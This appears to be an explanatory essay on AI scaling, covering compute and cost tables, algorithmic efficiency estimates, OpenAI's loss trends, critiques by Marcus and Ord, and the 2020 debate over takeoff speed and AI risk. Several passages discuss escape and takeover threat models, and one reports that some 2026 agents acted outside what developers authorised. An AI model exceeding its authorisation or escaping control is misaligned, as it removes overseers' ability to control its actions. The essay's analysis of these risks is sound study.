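|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $22 million | |
| $6 million | $26 million | 18% |
| $18 million | $38 million | 46% |
| $54 million | $74 million | 95% |
| $162 million | $182 million | 146% |
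| $486 million | $506 million | 178% |

The first tripling of post-training compute adds almost nothing to a model's total training compute. By the fifth, each tripling nearly triples the total, just as with pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, so it expected the period of small increases in the total to last not much more than a year and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

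That forecast seems to have come true. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on about 100,000 chips in Texas for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and averaged a third of that, the run used between 6 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Capabilities Index |
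|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 | not in the table |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 70 | 126 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 2 × 10²⁶ | about 700 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | perhaps 6–9 × 10²⁶ | 2,000–3,000 | 167 |

Only the GPT-3 figure comes from the developer. The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate, the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times that estimate, and the Astra figure depends on guesses about the chips and how well OpenAI used them. The last score comes from Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). So models began growing again in 2026, after one had improved without an increase in size.

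### Comparisons that hold something fixed

The index allows some cleaner comparisons than the GPT series does, because a few pairs of models share either their method or their compute.

| Earlier or smaller model | Later or larger model | Gain in points | What mainly differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (115.4) | Llama 3.1, 405 billion (129.0) | 13.6 | Size |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
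| Falcon-180B (111.7) | Kimi K2 (140.6) | 28.9 | Nearly two years of better methods |

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about the same amount of text, so the largest took about 50 times the compute of the smallest. Scores rose about eight points for each tenfold increase in compute. This gain was smaller between the 70-billion and 405-billion models than between the 8-billion and 70-billion ones, though the error bars are wide. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built R1 on the same pretrained network as V3 and released it 25 days later. R1's 6.6-point gain over V3 is equivalent to a little less than a tenfold increase in compute at the Llama rate, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved.

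The third pair is the strongest evidence against the claim that size alone produced the gains. Falcon-180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which at six operations per parameter per token took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses only about 30 billion of its parameters on each token and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴. It used slightly less compute and scored 29 points higher. It also outscored GPT-4.5, which probably used at least 70 times as much compute. Some of the difference may come from companies training with well-known benchmarks in mind, which the index can't separate from general ability.

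### How much better each operation became

Researchers measure this kind of progress as algorithmic efficiency, or how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Their estimates vary widely.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the best public model design and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They judged the models by ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable when the training text differs. At their largest budget, better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, which their results roughly support, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 in six years, halving every 13 months.

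*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over six years, halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 500. The factor would be about 35 at 14 months and more than 20,000 at 5 months.

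The highest claim comes from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run used half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $500,000. The advantage ranged from 15 to 127 times, depending on the rival model and the type of text. Nobody outside the company has checked the result. If it holds up, developers can get far more from each operation in 2026 than they could in 2020, and one using as much compute as GPT-3 took could match one of the strongest open models at prediction.

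Magic also published a rare comparison of its own models' loss at four sizes of training run, with the method held fixed. On private code, three successive, roughly tenfold increases in compute cut the loss by 10, 9 and 4 per cent. On research papers, the cuts were 12, 12 and 6 per cent. The return on multiplying compute, which held steady in the GPT-3 paper, therefore shrank in this series. Returns shrink in this way as loss nears the minimum set by the unpredictability of text, though a shortage of suitable data for the largest run would have the same effect.

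The small scale of these experiments is a reason for caution. Patel and Han trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. They think filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also argue that much design work was mainly useful for making larger runs possible, which efficiency measurements miss. A method that stops training from breaking down on 100,000 chips saves no compute on a small run. So some of what looks like pure scaling in the GPT series also required new ideas, some of which were useful only for scaling.

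### Prediction stalled, then improved

OpenAI recently reported the loss of its models from pretraining alone, measured on a held-out part of its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce a run of new results on open mathematical problems.

Most of the fall in loss came recently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz read the chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 27 points more than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and he concluded that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The loss fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, which Pachocki attributes mainly to long-term research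 and investment in compute, with a smaller contribution from AI systems.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same code, each token covers more code and the loss per token rises. With 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz mentions this concern without resolving it. The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford University, suspected that OpenAI's method of measurement produced the shape of the curve. He also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress.

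Raschka pointed out another gap in the chart, which is that it plots loss against time, not training compute. Under the original formula of Kaplan and colleagues, which ignores any floor on the loss, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 needs about 37 times the compute if nothing else changes. If better methods made each operation worth ten of the old ones, less than four times the compute would be enough. The curve is consistent with either account, and only OpenAI knows how much compute each point used.

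*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of the gain came from better text prediction. It covers 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured how well the pretrained version of each model predicts recent text (its loss), then fitted the finished model's index score as a straight-line function of that loss and the release date. When two models had the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of that improvement (interval 35 to 75) did not depend on better prediction.

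This is the best estimate of the split so far, and Epoch AI's figures roughly agree with it. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without long reasoning. But size doesn't account for all of the half that Ivanov assigns to better prediction, since better text and design also lower the loss. Ideas don't fully explain the other half either, because post-training and longer reasoning use more compute every year. All 19 models came after reasoning models were invented, so the fit leaves out the initial jump. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result carries over to closed models such as OpenAI's. He answered one of Ord's objections, at least for open models, by measuring loss on code, web pages and other text and getting much the same result from each.

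Even with complete data, some choices about how to count a model's compute would be arbitrary. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's compute should then count towards the small one. Finding new ideas also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, and it estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5 but needed more compute in total.

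### Marcus, Ord and the price of each gain

In an August 2025 essay, *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, Gary Marcus took GPT-5's elementary mistakes as confirmation of what he had argued since GPT-2, that scaling language models would not lead to general intelligence. He wants researchers to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols.

GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Marcus's argument than GPT-5, which OpenAI had not scaled up. OpenAI had good reason to believe in size and built GPT-4.5 ten times larger than GPT-4, but then found that smaller models with better post-training were more useful. Marcus was right that developers would need more than larger models to keep up the pace of improvement. However, the additions that worked were more reinforcement learning and more reasoning tokens in the same kind of network, and neither required the built-in symbolic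 knowledge he had called for. His complaint about reliability is separate, and higher average benchmark scores do not resolve it.

Ord's criticism is more quantitative. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) he stressed that under the scaling laws, often cited as grounds for optimism, performance improves very little with each added unit of compute. He argued that progress looked fast because spending grew even faster. He then examined the new methods in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on a mathematics competition against the compute for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute for reasoning during use. Both are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but the second rises about twice as steeply. By his reading, a developer has to multiply reinforcement learning compute by 10,000 to get the same improvement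 as letting a model reason for 100 times as long.

The developer pays for longer thinking with every question, but pays for training only once. Ord therefore argues that the new methods gave a large one-time gain from a very low base, and that each further gain will cost much more. This agrees with the table of triplings above. Epoch AI, which was optimistic about further scaling, also expected the period of cheap gains to end.

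People who disagreed with Ord mostly replied that pretraining was still producing gains. They argued that its returns had always been poor per added dollar, and had not become much worse for each multiplication of compute. GPT-4.5's place on the Llama trend and the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 support them, while Magic's last step supports Ord. Better methods also help the optimists, since a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth the same as a tenfold increase in budget, but such gains can't simply be bought.

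Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027, so the record to the end of 2026 can't confirm or refute him. His argument depends mainly on how long spending can keep multiplying. According to Infobae, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra. If its run lasted as many days as Astra's at the same prices, it would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. Two more fourfold increases would raise the cost to $32 billion to $64 billion.

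## Whether the scaling argument supports alarm about AI

Ord doubted that developers could keep multiplying their spending, but the people most worried about AI in 2020 thought developers had hardly begun to spend. In the careful version of their argument, a larger GPT would probably not take over the world, because it only predicts text. They were alarmed because GPT-3 showed that complicated networks in general can gain ability from size alone. An AI that did more than predict text might gain in the same way, and go within a few years from a toy to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything.

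Alexander's opening supplies the starting fact. The notes to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast quote him as writing that OpenAI's researchers were "very open about how it's the same thing but bigger". The conclusion needs four more claims:

- Systems that act in the world improve with size, as text predictors do.
- Somebody will pay to enlarge them quickly.
- The improvement continues past the level of the people who wrote the training text.
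- A system that capable would do serious harm.

GPT-3 was direct evidence for none of these, since OpenAI had tested only text prediction, mostly on tasks that people already do well.

### From predicting text to acting

A text predictor needs little extra machinery to act, even though the network itself only chooses tokens. A program describes a situation in words, the model continues the text with the next step to take, and the program carries out that step and adds the result to the text. This repeats until the task is done.

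Readers of the forum LessWrong soon discussed whether a successor to GPT-3 could drive a car if a program turned camera images into written descriptions. One reader thought developers would more likely enlarge the networks that already drove cars. Another objected that a car couldn't carry a big enough computer. A third calculated that the 3 kilowatts a car's air conditioner draws could run GPT-3 at about 700 pages an hour, and concluded that the obstacle would be the price of the chips.

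That summer, orthonormal suggested in "Developmental Stages of GPTs" that planning and causal reasoning might appear as language models grew. GPT-3's arithmetic made the idea plausible, though nobody could say how large a model would have to be. *How I’m thinking about GPT-N* mostly gives reasons for scepticism, but it takes seriously a related danger, that a simple agent could use a large language model to model the world and predict the result of each possible action. Nostalgebraist was less worried. In *larger language models may disappoint you* he wrote that many people on LessWrong worried about whether the first superhuman AI would resemble GPT. He thought people there and elsewhere often talked about GPT-3 as if it were far smarter than it seemed to him, while those who weren't scared often didn't seem to be paying attention.

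By 2026 the leading developers had built language models into agents that write and run code, search the web and operate other programs. The description "it only predicts text" fit how people used these networks in 2020, but it didn't limit what people could do with them. The agents also relied on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, so their success doesn't show that size alone turns a predictor into an agent.

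### Money for a much larger model

In an essay that Slashdot reposted in July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, argued that the money for far larger models already existed. He feared an "overhang", in which people have long been able to build a transformative AI but haven't because no one realised it was possible. When someone finally builds one, it is much more capable than anyone expected.

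Jones put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, for a combined total of very roughly $100 billion a year. A $1 billion model would cost 1 per cent of that.

He also thought GPT-3 had been expensive for the amount of computation it used. Its chips cost about $10,000 each, which over a year of use comes to roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. With the cheapest suitable graphics card, the figure was about $25. The table applies both prices to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

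| Model | Cost at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | Cost at $25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times the compute | $364 million | $9 million |
| 1,000 times the compute | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones treated the right-hand column as a lower bound because he suspected other bottlenecks kept developers from reaching it. He expected projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 on "timelines measured in months".

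Nine months later, a commenter on the essay that Slashdot had reposted asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. Jones called his essay "shrill" and said that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. Both forecasts were close. PaLM, with eight times GPT-3's compute, came out in April 2022. GPT-4, with perhaps 70 times, came out in March 2023, 32 months after the essay.

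He attributed his mistake to assuming that his own reaction to GPT-3 was typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to do so. Executives with the necessary budgets had also been harder to convince than he thought. His original essay contains another explanation. GPT-3's chips amounted to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a model 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales, and several companies couldn't all have built one within months.

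Jones predicted the price much more accurately. He expected a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute to cost about $1 billion. If the outside estimates are right, GPT-6 Astra used two to three times that much compute and cost no more than he predicted, but it arrived six years after GPT-3.

He also said that if the thousandfold model was obviously superior to people across a wide range of economic activities, investment would keep growing, in principle to $1 trillion, which he compared to the share of the US economy spent on the Apollo programme. If it wasn't, progress would slow to the pace of hardware improvements. Nvidia's chief executive expects OpenAI's next model to be larger still, so companies are behaving as if the first condition holds, or soon will.

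### Thousands of copies

One reader found the cost of training reassuring, because a system that takes millions of dollars to train can't quickly retrain itself into something better. Gwern replied that it didn't need to retrain, since GPT-3 could already pick up new tasks from its prompt. Once training ends, the developer can also run thousands of copies on the same hardware, use the model to improve other systems, and train smaller models to imitate it, sometimes at a hundredth of the size. He wrote that for neural networks a "foom", an explosive rise in ability, is "not merely possible, it's the default".

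The machines that trained GPT-3 could run many copies of it. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, enough to generate about 900 billion tokens. If training lasted a month, the same machines could produce 30 billion tokens a day, as much text as more than two million people writing 10,000 words each.

This is a strong argument about quantity. It explains why a model that could do a researcher's job would matter much more than one extra researcher. But two million copies of GPT-3 would all have made GPT-3's mistakes, including its errors in five-digit addition. Running each copy also gets more expensive as models grow. Jones estimated that GPT-3 could write 500 pages for a dollar and that a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, which he still considered cheap compared with people.

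### Whether imitation stops near the human level

Training a model to predict what people write would not obviously make its writing wiser than theirs. If the most likely continuation of a sentence is a common mistake, a perfect predictor will produce the mistake. On this view, further scaling brings a model closer to human ability and then stops helping.

Another LessWrong contributor drew a distinction between systems whose impressive results come directly from their training data and systems whose results don't, such as automated theorem provers and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The contributor expected GPT to get only as far as "squeezing more shallow patterns out of text" would take it. Known algorithms all seemed to reach a limit eventually. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, became very good at chess and Go very quickly and then levelled off.

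Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist who publishes a table of measurements copies the numbers from an instrument, but a model that predicts them needs to know how the experiment would turn out, which the scientist didn't know before running it. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement well after the model becomes more capable than the people who wrote the text. The signal may be too faint for a model to learn from, though, which was Gwern's own worry about the last fractions of a bit of prediction error.

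AlphaZero is a poor example for the objection, because it levelled off far above the best human players. It learned by winning games, not by imitating players, and developers have since given language models similar training on problems that a program can check. That training rewards a correct answer even if no person would have written it. OpenAI's recent models have produced new results on open mathematical problems. The objection is stronger for questions that no program can check, such as whether a policy is wise, because there the model still learns from people's text and judgements.

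Scott Alexander later questioned whether the nature of the intelligence matters. He imagined a future GPT killing everyone, and alien archaeologists then finding Alexander the Great and Caesar in its training data. The aliens conclude that it was only matching patterns and never showed any true intelligence. His response was, "So . . . what?" This is a good reply to people who infer safety from a lack of understanding, but it leaves open whether a pattern-matcher could kill everyone.

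### One graph, two readings

Another objection to the alarm is that the curves are smooth, so there will be time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligence. Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had. In 2020 somebody showed GPT-3 writing what looked like a working app from a short description, and Yudkowsky claimed it as "a substantial victory" for his model over Hanson's, since OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 for that task.

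In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed the question in a long written conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In 2018 Christiano had predicted a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year, whereas at a more usual 3 per cent it takes about 23 years. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argued that gradual improvement would give the world powerful AI earlier, before anything superintelligent exists.

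Yudkowsky doubted that the economy would give this warning. According to Alexander, he has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments have to approve the cars. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* gives some support to the idea that adoption lags. In 2022 Gwern observed that many organisations were still learning how to use remote work and spreadsheets.

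Christiano thought GPT-3 fitted his expectations much better than Yudkowsky's. He didn't believe it lacked some "core of generality", and expected systems like it to "gracefully glide up" to human level. A commenter supported his view with a graph of scores on Penn Treebank, an old collection of text that researchers use to test language models. GPT-3 was the last dip on the graph. The commenter estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years, and suggested that OpenAI's marketing explained much of the excitement.

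Gwern pointed out that OpenAI hadn't even tweeted the paper. His main objection was that the Penn Treebank score measures nothing anyone cares about. On his account, a model that needs 0.95 bits per character is a laughable toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful, and nothing in the numbers reveals this beforehand. He listed questions that the line can't answer:

- At what score could a model break into computers and escape onto the internet?
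- Which ability will appear next?
- How low must the score go before the model can support a business worth billions?

The commenter replied that researchers do study how such scores relate to other things. In a Google paper, a chatbot's prediction score had a nearly linear relationship with people's ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark, and was sceptical of a view whose supporters couldn't name a quantity to forecast themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the events that matter are milestones, which are hard to define before they happen. He asked Christiano to predict what would and wouldn't appear over the next five years.

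Another participant compared the problem to Go. Someone who plots the ratings of Go programs can draw a horizontal line at the rating of the best professionals and predict roughly when the programs will start winning, even if the wins come suddenly. Nobody knows where to draw the equivalent line for language models, which would mark the prediction score at which a model could do security research or run a company.

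Those five years are nearly over. Christiano has been more accurate about average scores. Epoch AI's index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its earlier rate of 14 points a year, and developers achieved this with the same broad kind of network as GPT-3. But Gwern has been more accurate about milestones, because a forecaster who had known in advance that OpenAI's loss would reach 0.76 could not have predicted that new mathematical results would begin at that point. Smooth progress is therefore only weakly reassuring, since the date when a dangerous ability appears can be uncertain by years even when the next score is predictable.

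### A smooth curve can be fast

Smooth progress can still be fast. One LessWrong contributor, describing a takeoff without a sudden jump, expected algorithmic efficiency to double about once a year with human researchers alone, similar to the estimates of 8 to 13 months for recent years. Once AI does most of the research, efficiency might double in six months, and each later doubling would take less time than the one before.

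The contributor didn't say how much sooner, and the answer depends heavily on that. The table shows how long ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) would take if the first took six months.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| The same | 5 years |
| 10% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 30% shorter | 1.6 years |
| 50% shorter | 1 year |

At one doubling a year, the same gain would take ten years. All four rows describe smooth curves, and three of them fit "a few years or less". The contributor's forecast begins only when AI does most of the research, so how much AI contributes now matters a great deal.

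OpenAI's chief scientist gave AI systems only a smaller share of the credit for the recent fall in his company's loss. Epoch AI's index doesn't show the pace doubling either. Both are imperfect evidence, because he was judging his own company's work and the index measures results. Faster research might not show up in the index if each new point is harder to gain than the last. Growing budgets could equally be holding up a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

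GPT-3 couldn't reliably add five-digit numbers, and six years later its successors were settling open problems in mathematics. That progress was quick, but it took several thousand times the compute, new training methods and work by many companies, and it hasn't led to superintelligence. The record so far is closer to a gradual takeoff than to the few-year takeoff in the 2020 argument, although it covers only the period in which people did most of the research.

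### Ability without a motive

A system can be very capable without having harmful goals. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, not for gaining power or influencing which text comes next. On this view, the scaling laws describe competence and are not a reason for alarm on their own.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an AI system can cause harm without malice. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a system divides ten hours of computer time between its own task, x, and other people's work, y. If its reward depends only on x, it sets x = 10 and y = 0, leaving no time for the other users. A more capable system can find solutions like this in more places, including ones its designers never thought of.

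Russell was also hopeful about commercial incentives, since companies gain by building systems that defer to customers, which is what customers want. A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2020 that GPT-3 weakened this hope. The model was useful for many tasks even though it followed users' wishes unreliably, so a company might be able to sell a system that nobody could fully control. The contributor didn't expect GPT-6 to be the first general AI, but worried that people might build one along similar lines, with similar faults. The contributor acknowledged that showing that dangerous designs are possible is weak evidence of danger until someone also shows that people are likely to build them.

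Later events support both sides. Developers spent heavily on training models to follow instructions, as the incentives Russell described would predict. But in 2026 some AI agents acted outside what their developers had authorised. These incidents show that developers ran capable systems before they could reliably control them, which is the step for which the 2020 argument had the least evidence. They are not evidence that the agents had lasting aims of their own. Alexander later described the worry similarly, as a world in which AIs are far more capable than self-driving cars but still unpredictable.

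A model's size doesn't determine how well its developer specifies its objective or enforces limits on it. Someone can accept the scaling laws and still not be alarmed if they believe methods of control will improve as fast as the models do.

### Whether to enlarge models early

People who accepted the danger still disagreed about whether it was better to build large models soon. Orthonormal had mentioned that building them early might help because it "reduces the chance of a hardware overhang". If developers use new chips as they become available, each model is only somewhat better than the last, and people can learn from its failures. The first large model will be a much bigger jump if everyone waits ten years.

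Alexander later set out the opposing case, that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". By his account, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected human-like AI in 2040 and superintelligence around 2043, which gave safety researchers about twenty years to learn how to control it. If OpenAI's spending brings those dates forward, the researchers have less time, even though no chatbot has hurt anyone. The forecasters were also already expecting something like the fast takeoff of the 2020 argument, with only about three years between human-like AI and superintelligence.

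The two positions differ over when safety research is most useful. If researchers learn little until they have powerful models to study, building those models early does less harm and teaches researchers more. If the important work can be done on small models or on paper, speeding up leaves fewer years to do it. GPT-3 was not evidence for either position. Jones still believed in 2021 that developers could be spending vastly more, but he said he was "not unhappy" that they weren't.

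Sounding the alarm might have sped up AI development. When Gwern explained in the comments on Jones's essay why Google and DeepMind hadn't built their own GPT-3, one reader worried that he had in effect written a persuasive case for competing with OpenAI. Another replied that any executive would ask why a competitor had something they lacked. A third pointed out that carmakers could have concluded at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, but had been slow to switch. Google and DeepMind trained models larger than GPT-3 within two years, but their researchers had read OpenAI's paper too, so there is no way to tell whether the warnings made any difference.
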